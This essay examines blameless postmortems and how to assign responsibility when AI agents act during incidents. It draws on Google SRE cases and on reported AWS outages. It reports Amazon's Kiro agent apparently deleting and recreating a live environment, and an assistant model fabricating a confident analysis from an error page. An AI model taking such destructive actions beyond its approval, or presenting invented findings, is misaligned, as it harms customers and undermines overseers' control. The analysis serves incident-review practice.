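# Blameless postmortems and responsibility when an AI agent acted during an incident

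## Incident command, on-call duty and the blameless postmortem

A blameless postmortem is a written review of a failure in which the writers assume that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew, and look for causes in the conditions those people worked under. Companies that run online services write one after an incident, which is an unplanned disruption or degradation of a service that needs a coordinated response. Software engineers borrowed the practice from aviation and health care, and they borrowed a system of command from firefighters, who devised it in 1968 to manage wildfires. Both practices concern people, covering who directs them in an emergency and how colleagues treat them afterwards. Teams have recently begun to give part of the emergency work to AI agents, which read monitoring data, suggest repairs and sometimes make changes in production, the live systems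 that customers use. One has to know how the older practices work without AI agents before judging whether they can include them.

### One outage, from page to postmortem

*Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering (SRE, the company's name for keeping large services running), follows a real outage of Google Kubernetes Engine almost minute by minute. Customers use the service to run software across groups of machines called clusters. At 6:41 one Thursday morning, Pacific time, a pager in London alerted Zara, the on-call engineer, whose job was to respond when a service failed. Automated tests that create new clusters were failing, more than 60% of the time in two zones.

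She checked whether the fault had reached real customers and found that they could not create clusters, though existing ones worked. At 7:06 she declared an incident. Google advises engineers to declare early. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of its earlier SRE book, gives three tests, any one of which is enough: the repair needs a second team, customers can see the outage, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved the problem. The workbook illustrates the harm of waiting with a 2017 case in which engineers handled a fault in the Google Home smart speaker as an ordinary bug for about two weeks. They stopped the symptoms three times before they found the cause, and over one weekend users lost half of their requests.

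When Zara declared the incident, she became its incident commander, the person who directs the response, assigns the work and has the final say until it is over. Atlassian's *What is an incident commander?* describes this as a role, not a job title. The commander directs the specialists but leaves the repair to them, and a good one will remove anyone who becomes a distraction from a call, even the chief executive. Zara did not yet work that way. She was helping to troubleshoot while also explaining the outage to a support engineer, who posted a notice to customers by 7:24, and her colleagues were choosing for themselves what to investigate.

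By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel, but nobody had found a cause or a mitigation (a way to reduce the harm before removing its cause, such as rolling back to an earlier version). London normally passed on-call duty to Seattle at 10, but Zara handed over command earlier to Il-Seong, a senior engineer in Seattle who knew the command system better. He made her operations lead, in charge of the hands-on repair, gave communications to another colleague and called in experts from across the company.

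At 9:56 the responders (anyone, human or agent, who diagnoses or repairs during an incident) suspected a component that signs security certificates, which would not start because the packaged copy of its software was corrupt. The copy seemed to come from DockerHub, an outside library of such packages. Il-Seong assigned owners to two fixes: getting Docker to repair the package, and reconfiguring the clusters to fetch it from Google's own store. The engineers on the second fix were 90% done when they found another place that used the bad path and had to start again. Meanwhile Tugay, an engineer testing a different idea, discovered that the clusters were already fetching the package from a mirror inside Google, so the corrupt copy was in Google's own storage. Il-Seong paged the team that ran it at 11:37, the team deleted the copy at 11:59, and by 12:11 the errors had stopped.

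One known person has to be in command throughout an incident, so Google prescribes even the words of a handover. The outgoing commander tells the successor, "You're now the incident commander, okay?", stays on the line until the successor firmly accepts, and lets everyone else know. Google's sample incident record, which O'Reilly's *Example Incident State Document* reproduces, has a line for the current commander and another for the next. PagerDuty, which sells on-call software, changed commanders every four hours during a 2017 incident that lasted more than ten hours. The last commander checked with each on-call engineer that the services had recovered, declared the incident over, and assigned the postmortem before closing it.

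Only the operations team, working under its lead, should modify the system during an incident. Google calls making changes without telling the person in charge "freelancing" and illustrates the danger with an invented outage. Malcolm, an engineer whom a colleague has phoned for help, tries to improve the processor settings in production without telling Mary, who is in charge of the repair. The last working servers restart with his change and fail. Malcolm meant well and may have been a better engineer than Mary, but the harm came from a change she did not know about.

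Zara's outage ended in a postmortem with 28 action items. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, from the SRE book, defines a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the actions responders took, the causes, and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat. Teams agree beforehand on what triggers one, commonly data loss, downtime beyond a threshold, or any intervention by the on-call engineer, such as a rollback. Many reviewers now prefer the term "contributing factors", meaning conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe, because large failures seldom have a single root cause. In Zara's case these included thin logging, dependence on specialists, and the lack of a tool for rolling every package back to a known good version. Google estimates that such a rollback would have mitigated the outage by 10 a.m., two hours before anyone understood it.

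### The argument against blame

Postmortem meetings can go badly. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill*, an article for practitioners, describes the usual one. A group meets for an hour a few days after the incident and goes over who did or did not do what. People may throw blame around, and someone may say they are all blameless, before the group rushes to a list of repairs.

John Allspaw, an engineering leader at the online marketplace Etsy, had set out an alternative in a 2012 essay that he later reposted on his site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He began with what he called the traditional view of human error, in which a careless person causes the failure and the remedy is to fire, restrict or retrain that person. When managers act on this view, other engineers trust them less, and the next one to make a mistake withholds details. Managers then know less about how people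 really work, and engineers stop hearing about dormant faults in the system. Errors become more likely, and the next one leads to another punishment, which starts the cycle again.

Server logs can show which command ran and when, but not what the engineer expected it to do, what they assumed, or the order in which events seemed to happen. Allspaw wanted these details from the people closest to the failure, and he thought they would share them only if they had no punishment to fear.

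Allspaw also thought the answers were worth having because of what safety researchers call local rationality. *Systems Thinking for Safety*, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, states that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, their understanding of the situation and their focus of attention. *Local Rationality*, from Canada's National Energy Board, adds that experience, social norms and the resources at hand, among other things, shape that understanding. Allspaw says more bluntly that the engineer would not have taken the action if it had not made sense at the time.

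Put like that, the principle is nearly true by definition. No investigation could refute it, and it doesn't tell us whether the decision was good. It is useful because it makes an investigator ask what the person saw and believed that made the action look right. Allspaw took from the safety literature a contrast between "first stories", which end at the human error, and "second stories", which treat the error as an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation. A first story of the cluster outage would be that engineers lost an hour and a half on the wrong package library. The second story is that the available signs pointed to DockerHub, that the logs had too little detail to correct the engineers, and that the people rebuilding the configuration did not know a mirror was already in use. Only the second story suggests anything to repair. Google's own account of that morning still includes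 a brief first story, the remark that Zara could have been much more proactive.

Allspaw's essay described the outlook but gave no practical advice, as he admitted when Etsy (2016) announced a manual on the subject. That manual, the *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* by Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg (2016), applies local rationality to interviewing. A facilitator who had no part in the incident asks open questions about what people did and noticed, rather than why it went wrong. Before the meeting, the facilitator talks to the people others would usually blame, finds out how anxious they are, and reminds them that hindsight makes their choices look embarrassing. According to the guide, the aim is not to produce a list of repairs, but most of the industry disagrees. In survey data cited in *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill*, 91% of respondents regard recording repairs as the core purpose of a postmortem.

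### What blameless does not mean

Allspaw expected readers to object that blameless postmortems let everyone off the hook. He replied that engineers remain responsible for helping the company become safer, and that those who feel safe are keen to help because they know their own mistakes best. Google's workbook also keeps people responsible. Its chapter *Postmortem Culture* recommends a single owner to see each postmortem through and an owner for every action item, on the grounds that declared ownership leads to accountability, which leads to action.

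Sidney Dekker, a professor whose work on error Allspaw drew on, has given the fullest account of the accountability that remains without blame. In *Just Culture*, he addresses the suspicion that a forgiving organisation cannot hold anyone to account. A "just culture" is an organisation's attempt to balance safety and accountability, and Dekker distinguishes a retributive approach from a restorative one. The book's opening, *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, lists the questions for each. In a retributive process, people ask which rule someone broke, who did it, how bad the breach was, what the person deserves and who decides. In a restorative process, people ask who has been hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need. In a checklist for such reviews, Dekker (2024) treats an account as something people tell and learn from, so that the aim of accountability is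 future repair.

Many organisations that profess a just culture still allow for discipline. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* describes a scheme common in hospitals that sorts behaviour into three classes. Hospitals respond to human error by redesigning the system and to at-risk behaviour by coaching, while recklessness, a conscious disregard of substantial risk, may warrant disciplinary action. The class depends on the behaviour, not on how much damage followed. This differs from Google's rule that a postmortem assumes everyone had good intentions, because someone must decide who was reckless. *Restorative Just Culture* objects to the procedures that hospital leaders use for that decision, which typically end in warnings and suspensions, and warns that "being just cultured" in this way can harm both the staff and the organisation. A software team can assume good intentions inside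 the review and leave rare cases of recklessness to a separate process, but engineers will speak freely only as long as they believe that the two are separate.

People often confuse accountability, blame and legal liability. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and see that it is repaired, and it can exist without fault. PagerDuty's incident commander, for example, assigned the 2017 postmortem to the team on call for the service, without anyone having to find that team at fault first. Blame is the judgement that someone was at fault and deserves censure or sanction. Legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation. Courts and regulators decide it by their own rules, so a manager's promise not to blame staff cannot stop a prosecution or a customer's lawsuit. That is why Denmark needed an act of parliament to protect pilots and air traffic controllers who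 report their mistakes.

### How good the evidence is

The Danish case is also some of the best evidence for the first link in Allspaw's circle, that fear leads people to stay silent. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information act forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of occurrence reports. According to Christensen (2007), half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. The 2001 law made reports confidential and barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported, and a paper for ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, noted a clear improvement after two years. In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought three air traffic controllers to trial over a 1998 incident in which a jet had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. The court did not punish them but held that they were not free of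 blame, and controllers then filed half as many incident reports, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased greatly in every reporting system that became confidential.

All of these figures compare report counts before and after a change, without a comparison group. Denmark introduced secrecy and immunity together, so we cannot credit its later gain to either alone, and the 1998 collapse followed exposure rather than punishment. More reports are good evidence that people became more willing to talk, but they don't show whether flying became safer.

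The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 American hospitals and compared their answers with public quality ratings and a national survey of safety culture. The great majority had adopted just culture. HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* puts the number at 211 and reports that more than half of the hospitals believed it had helped. Edwards found no improvement in how punitively hospitals responded to error and no association between just culture and the quality ratings. Either the policy does little or many hospitals adopted it in name only, and we cannot determine which from a survey of this kind.

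*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 quantitative studies of how health-care organisations treat staff after an incident, only one of which measured disclosure. Forty measured staff distress or recovery, and none followed incident reporting or speaking up over time. Non-punitive cultures were associated with less distress, but most of the studies were one-off surveys in which staff described themselves, and the reviewers drew no causal conclusion. Mersey Care, an English health trust that took a restorative approach, is a more hopeful case, though it is only one organisation. *The last resort* describes more adverse-event reporting there, along with fewer suspensions and dismissals.

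There is even less evidence for software. *Psychological safety in software workplaces* (2025) collected 28 studies of whether team members feel able to speak up without being punished for it, and *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026) found that the literature associates this feeling with productivity and software quality. Blameless review is at most one source of the feeling, and neither survey isolates its effect. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) concerns a later step in Allspaw's circle. It describes engineers at a large technology company who kept fixing individual faults after configuration changes and doubted that the organisation was learning the general lesson. Engineers may therefore be candid about what happened without the service becoming more reliable.

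The remaining evidence is testimony from companies that practise blameless review. Google states with confidence that its postmortem culture has given it fewer outages, but publishes no figures with the claim. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that people at Etsy write to colleagues unprompted to describe an error and warn others against making it. These companies know their own operations well, but they are also advertising their culture. Evidence from outside software gives fair support to the claim that punishment makes people withhold information. The claim that blameless review makes online services fail less often rests, so far, mostly on the considered opinion of people who practise it.

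### Where an agent enters

Automated software played a part in incidents well before language models did. The workbook's chapter on postmortems describes an incident in which Google's maintenance software wiped the disks of machines worldwide. Engineers were retiring one rack of servers when part of the automated process failed, and they ran it again to find out why. The second run's list of machines to erase was empty because the first run had already dealt with them. A bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes it had sent every machine of that type to be erased. The chapter includes a bad postmortem, which holds one engineer solely responsible and proposes making humans less error-prone, and a good one, which addresses the bug and the lack of limits on how much one operation could affect. Neither postmortem had to explain any judgment by the software,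 which had followed instructions that anyone could read.

An operations agent is a language-model system that reads operational data, chooses its own steps and may change production. A coding agent, which is made for writing software, becomes an operations agent when someone gives it access to live systems. Because nobody wrote out the agent's steps in advance, reviewers cannot find the reason for a step by reading a script. The local rationality question they ask of a person therefore begins to look as though it might apply to a program. What they can ask about depends on which of three roles the agent played in the incident.

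During an incident, an agent may only have diagnosed the problem. If one had joined Zara's responders and named DockerHub as the cause, it would have made the same mistake as the humans, and Il-Seong would still have chosen what to do about it. The agent may instead have proposed a change that a human approved, such as the rebuilt configuration. A person then made the decision, though perhaps with a minute to read the proposal and no independent way to check it. Or the agent may have made the change itself, deleting the stored package or rolling back every cluster without human approval. An agent's autonomy level is how far it may go without approval. Google grades it from L0 (manual) to L4 (full).

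One agent can take all three parts in a single morning. It may diagnose a problem at seven, get approval for a restart at eight, and change a setting at nine without being asked. A postmortem finding that "the agent caused the outage" is therefore too coarse. Reviewers have to determine the agent's part in each action separately, so they need the agent trace, a time-ordered record of what the agent received, wrote and did, and of who approved its actions.

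## The view that the agent is a tool and the error is its user's

A team writing a postmortem can treat an AI agent as a tool. On this view, when an agent causes an outage, the error belongs to the person who used it or to the people who decided what it could access, rather than to the agent. Amazon took this position publicly in February 2026, after the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's coding agents had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. The dispute that followed is a good test of the view, although Amazon has not published its postmortem, which would be the most useful evidence.

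### The case for treating an agent as a tool

An agent has only the power over a live system that people give it. In a cloud service, every request to change something is made under an identity, and that identity has a role, which is in effect a list of permitted actions. The access-control system refuses any action not on the list, whether a person, a script or a language model requested it. If an agent deletes a database, somebody must have given permission to do so to the agent or to the engineer whose identity it used.

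Something other than an AI agent could therefore have caused the same damage. Google's disk-erasing maintenance software caused its damage without a language model, and an engineer with the same access might do as much with a mistyped command. If a team blames the model and switches to a better one, the dangerous permission stays in place, and another script or a tired engineer could cause the same damage.

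Another argument for this view is practical. A team that uses a vendor's language model usually cannot retrain it, and nobody can promise that it will never attempt something destructive. But the team can remove a permission from a role the same afternoon and require a second engineer to approve changes to production. Removing a permission also protects against errors nobody has anticipated, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do.

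The blameless tradition can also support this view. "The AI went rogue" is what Allspaw called a first story, with a program in place of the careless engineer, and an organisation that accepts it may investigate no further. Someone who regards the agent as a tool has to ask who connected it to production, what role it had and who was supposed to check its work.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see and manage their spending, failed in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, the agent determined that the best course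 was to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of resources the system ran on. That step is routine in a test environment, where no customer notices the interruption, but Kiro was working on a live system.

The newspaper's sources also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. According to the sources, the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making the changes, although AWS normally required this. A senior AWS employee, speaking of this event and another, said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

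In a reply on its news site, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. It said the issue stemmed from a misconfigured role and could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, only one service in one of its 39 geographic regions had failed, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

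The two accounts agree on much. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved, though it called this a coincidence. By making peer review mandatory, it implied that review had not been mandatory before. In its post, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted the environment, and it called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration to compare with the 13 hours. The extent of the failure is also in doubt. AWS told The Decoder that it affected one of the company's two regions in mainland China. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Cost Explorer went down for the whole of AWS's mainland China partition, but he gives no source.

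A larger gap concerns who, if anyone, approved the deletion. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS told the magazine that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it asks for authorisation before taking any. This safeguard is separate from the role's limits on what the agent can do, because it makes the agent wait for a human. Amazon has explained what was wrong with the role but has not said publicly what happened to the authorisation request. Perhaps Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, with or without reading the proposal. Or perhaps someone had turned the requests off so that the agent could work without interruption, in which case no human considered the deletion. A reviewer would need to know which, and the answer may well be in AWS's internal report on the event, which the company never shared publicly,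 according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

### The disputed second event

Amazon's statements about another outage are harder to follow, because their wording changed within about a day. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about this outage, which involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Landymore describes it as the earlier of the two in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. A Reuters story, reprinted by DZRH News as *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December* (2026), dates both to December.

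In its statement for the newspaper's original article, Amazon did not deny the second event. "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error," it said, adding that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In the post on its news site, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire reported on the post, an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, outside the AWS business.

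These statements can all be true if Amazon had a second outage that involved an AI tool, occurred outside AWS and was, in Amazon's view, user error. But someone who read only the post could easily conclude that there had been no second event, even though Amazon had already given the newspaper an explanation for one. No public document identifies the system that failed, how long it was down or what Q Developer did to it.

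### "User error" as a finding

A blameless review would go beyond "user error" and ask why the engineer thought it safe to give Kiro the task. Amazon's wording suggests an answer. If the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may also have expected narrower ones and relied on the access controls to stop anything drastic, which would have been reasonable. The mistake would then lie with whoever had set up the role, perhaps long before, or with the practice of letting agents inherit all of their operators' permissions. It is unclear which of these people Amazon means by the "user".

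Amazon's response to the event was better than its description of it. The peer review rule, as announced, covers production access in general, so it would also catch a dangerous change by an engineer who had never used Kiro. Amazon also pointed to its version of the postmortem, the Correction of Error process, which it says it has used for more than two decades. Staff review the postmortems together and learn from incidents whether or not customers noticed them, so they can address weaknesses before they do more harm. Amazon's statements mention no punishment. Its remedies included staff training, but this was general training rather than the retraining of a culprit that Allspaw criticised.

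So Amazon told the public a first story but made a repair that fits a second story. The public version still matters because engineers read it and learn how their employer may describe them when an agent they supervise breaks something. Quinn accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool. If Allspaw is right about the effect of fear, the next engineer in that position will say less about what they asked the agent to do and why they trusted it.

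A finding of user error also leaves out the pressure on the user. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption closely. Landymore complains that when the AI fails, the blame will always fall on the employee and never on "the bosses pushing it". Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, has since called measures such as the adoption of AI tools "deeply flawed" and warned of bad outcomes if managers use them as targets. The memo's examples are higher costs and needless complexity, not outages. But in a blameless review of the December event, reviewers would have asked whether a weekly-use goal made it seem sensible to give the agent a job on a live system.

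### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's claim that the same issue could occur with any developer tool is almost certainly true in the sense that a script running with the same role could also have deleted the environment. That does not show that a script was as likely to do so. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it released no figures. A comparison would require knowing how many production changes agents and people had each made, and what share of each group's changes had caused incidents. Landymore replies that language models are known to fabricate facts, which is true but does not show how often agents' changes cause incidents.

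An agent also differs in kind from a script. When a script deletes an environment, somebody has usually written the deletion into it, and a colleague can read that line before anyone runs it. The engineers gave Kiro a task, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent itself chose to carry it out by deleting the environment. AWS presents this freedom as the attraction of agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the company's re:Invent 2026 conference that agents are flexible because "they're instructed with intentions and goals". It is awkward to sell a product on its ability to find its own steps and then describe it as a tool like any other when one of those steps is bad.

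Defenders of the tool view can reasonably reply that a team could have prevented the outage without knowing why Kiro chose deletion. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete this environment without a colleague's consent, the access-control system would have blocked Kiro's attempt, and Cost Explorer would have kept running until someone approved the change. The same rule would have stopped a careless engineer or a faulty script.

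For this outage the reply seems right, provided that the colleague would have examined the request properly. It is less helpful when a team has to decide which permissions are safe, because some destructive actions are also repairs. Google's engineers ended the Kubernetes outage by deleting a stored package, which an agent with no permission to delete anything could not have done. Companies give experienced engineers broad roles partly because they trust them to recognise when a permitted action would be foolish. An agent that inherits such a role may lack that judgement, so a role that is acceptable for the engineer can be much too broad for the agent. To decide how broad the agent's role should be, the team has to study how the agent makes its choices, which the tool view was supposed to make unnecessary.

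Tools can also be defective, and Amazon accepts this about its other software. AWS said a bug in its automation software caused a far more disruptive outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and affected Snapchat and Venmo, among others. A bug makes an ordinary program do something its programmers didn't intend, and they can hope to find it in the code. It is much less clear what would count as a bug in an agent that was free to choose a method and chose a bad one. By calling the December event user error, Amazon implied that Kiro had worked as it should, but it has published nothing that would let anyone check.

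### When the agent only gives advice

Access controls on an agent help little if the agent changes nothing itself. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the argument that followed, in which Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

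The remark about the systems is helpful, because limits on how far one change can spread would have contained the damage whoever gave the advice. But restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented the mistake, since the engineer made the change. The engineer needed some sign that the advice rested on an old page, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. The description "unrelated to AI" is hard to defend. Bad advice that an engineer acted on is surely a contributing factor, and so is the outdated wiki.

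Press reports gave AI a larger role. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document for an operations meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. That person may have been correcting a mistake or suppressing an embarrassing finding, and we can't determine which from the two versions alone. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established.

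Reports also conflict on the approvals that Amazon then required. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, again relying on the Financial Times, states that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Business Insider, whose report NDTV summarises, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, under which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* calls the measures temporary and says they were meant to add "controlled friction" while the company built longer-term safeguards. If the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had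 used AI, Amazon could have imposed it and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. People who see the agent as a tool would also recommend a rule that covers every change.

### The seller's interest and later practice

Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and sells other agents to AWS customers. GeekWire points out that this makes stories about outages caused by AI particularly unwelcome, and it also gives Amazon a reason to prefer a finding of user error. Quinn notes that AWS usually handles an outage with a terse status notice and, if the outage was bad enough, a later summary. He cannot recall it previously publishing a demand that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption, yet Amazon published two such posts in three weeks. Quinn is a satirist as well as a consultant, and the anonymous employees may have had their own reasons to fault tools they were under pressure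 to use. Amazon's finding may still be correct, but its interest is a reason to want the evidence, starting with the misconfigured role, the engineer's request and the approval settings. The vendor can also be the one that sets a bad permission. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that an AWS platform for running agents gave them an excessively broad role by default, which AWS did not fix until September 2026.

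Amazon's later practice has been more cautious than its argument that an agent is like any other tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own servers. After an alarm at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, the agent took under 14 minutes to add a diagnosis and a recommended next step to the incident ticket. The on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. In June 2026, AWS announced AWS Continuum, a service for repairing security flaws. According to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*, it also starts in a mode that requires human sign-off, though customers can later let it apply defined fixes on its own.

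At re:Invent, AWS announced a product that gives every agent a verifiable identity and its own credentials. According to the Financial Times account of December 2025, AWS had given its agents the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. If an agent has a separate identity, a team can give it narrower permissions than its operator has, and can tell from the access logs whether the agent or the operator made a change.

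## The view that the agent's reasoning should be reviewed like a responder's

Some practitioners think that reviewers in a postmortem should ask the same questions about an agent that they ask about a human responder: what it saw, what it concluded, and why that conclusion was likely given what it saw. They expect the answers to lead to better repairs, whether or not the agent has feelings or a reputation to protect.

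### Why ask what the agent saw

Kiro's reported deletion of the Cost Explorer environment illustrates what the question adds. Someone who regards the agent as a tool asks who gave it permission to delete the environment, while someone who reviews its reasoning also asks whether anything in its inputs marked the environment as live. If nothing did, AWS could label its environments, which would help both future agents and new employees. If a label was there and the agent went ahead anyway, the problem with the agent is more serious, and the team should restrict what it can do. The term "user error" applies to both cases, even though they need different fixes.

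A team using a vendor's model still controls most of what the model receives: its instructions, the documents retrieved for it and the results of its tool calls. The team can add a missing log or update a stale document, but it can do little with a finding that "the model was wrong". Cribl's *AI incidents are decision failures. Your postmortem should reflect that* complains that teams often debate for hours whether the model was wrong before they ask whether it had the information it needed. The article recommends extending the existing postmortem to reconstruct the conditions of the decision. Cribl sells software for handling monitoring data, so it has a commercial reason to find that data was missing.

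Reviewers can also rerun an agent fifty times on its saved inputs and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. They can then add the information they think it lacked and count again. This wouldn't work with a human responder, who would already know the answer on the second run.

The most fully documented support comes from a personal assistant rather than a cloud service. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 postmortems from the assistant, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In four incidents the model made something up. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page where the model expected news, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Wu argues that in all four the model behaved as its developers had trained it to, continuing fluently from whatever text it received, and that the fault lay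 in the software that fed it error messages and stale alerts. The repairs therefore included keeping such text away from the model. The system's owner and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without an independent check, so the study illustrates the argument but cannot show how often it holds.

Researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how people and systems cope with unexpected trouble, offer parts of this argument without adopting it. Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, comes closest in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026). Human responders are prone to fixation, which means they keep pursuing one hypothesis long after it has stopped being productive. Hochstein sees the same habit in coding agents and doubts that any single agent will ever be free of it. For both, he recommends adding another responder with a different perspective, but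 he does not say how to review an agent afterwards. *AI in SRE* (Nash and Ostrow, 2026), which announces a conference discussion of what works and what fails when AI supports production, takes no position on how to review an agent either.

In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) revives the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning that a machine's actions can be right for its model of the world when the actual world is different. This is close to local rationality for machines. Woods also describes a study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents by tracing what the automation did. One of their findings was that one automated system can compensate for another's misbehaviour until the crew inherit an aircraft that is hard to recover. The view only requires investigators to put the machine at the centre of their account, and the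 study shows that they can do this without treating it as a colleague.

### Four more fields for the template

Tian Pan makes the most specific proposal, in tianpan.co's *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*. The article opens with an outage on Pan's own team. An agent read the runbook for a stuck queue, decided that the symptoms matched a different problem, and ran the recovery script for that problem. The template had no place to record this, so the person writing the postmortem put "The runbook for queue-stuck recovery was incorrect" under root cause, although the runbook was fine. The action items were to tighten the runbook's wording and add a confirmation prompt to the script, and Pan says that neither addressed the actual failure. Pan names no company and gives no date, so readers cannot check the story.

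Standard templates ask for a trigger, a root cause and a list of changes, and Pan thinks they work only when the cause is something an engineer can point to and fix. Pan would add four fields:

- what the agent inferred, copied word for word from the agent trace;
- what the correct inference would have been;
- what signal the agent missed;
- what change to its tools or information would have produced the correct inference.

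A change to the prompt does not qualify for the last field. In an earlier tianpan.co post, *Why 'Fix the Prompt' Is a Root Cause Fallacy*, Pan compares blaming a "bad prompt" to blaming the last developer who touched a file. The prompt is always imperfect, so a team in a hurry can always blame it, but the same kind of failure returns two weeks later in another feature.

Pan also replaces the single label "AI failure" with four categories, arguing that each needs a different repair. In an agent failure, the model had the right context and tools but still planned badly, so the team adds a test case to catch the next instance. In a tool failure, the plan was sensible but a tool returned wrong data or left out the relevant part, so the team repairs the tool. In a data failure, the agent worked from stale, incomplete or corrupted information. In a handoff failure, the agent escalated to a human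 at the wrong point, or a human approved a plan they should have rejected. One incident can involve several of these failures.

The statement on Amazon's site about the outdated wiki incident identifies a data failure, since the page was out of date, and a handoff failure, since an engineer acted on the tool's advice. It doesn't give the advice itself, the correct answer or any sign of the page's age that the tool could have used. Amazon would have found it difficult to call the cause "unrelated to AI" if it had needed to fill in those details.

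Wu would also have any report on an agent state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. In Wu's system, people found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output, often while every automated check was passing. Pan's fields would not show this, because they describe a single inference and not how long it took anyone to doubt it.

Pan attributes only one incident to a named company, Firetiger, whose data ingestion system failed on 1 March 2026. According to Firetiger's postmortem, which Pan quotes, the company's triage agent "knew just what the problem was" and would have rolled back the change if it had had the necessary tools and connections. Pan lists two other contributors: a timing fault in the system that builds and tests the code, and a bug in how builds were attributed. Pan objects that the agent's inference appears only as an aside.

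The objection is fair, because a team deciding whether to trust an agent needs a record of its correct diagnoses as well as its mistakes. But the postmortem's remark that the agent "would have rolled back" is a prediction, because an agent can identify a fault and still choose a poor mitigation. Firetiger could test the prediction by connecting a rollback tool to a copy of the system and giving the agent the same evidence again.

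### How Google grades its agent's failures

Google already reviews one of its agents in roughly this way and has automated much of the work. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that acts as the first responder to production alerts. It investigates, tests hypotheses and selects a mitigation. A human must approve the mitigation for critical operations, but the agent may act alone in minor incidents. It has run on thousands of incidents, and Google stores the trace of every run.

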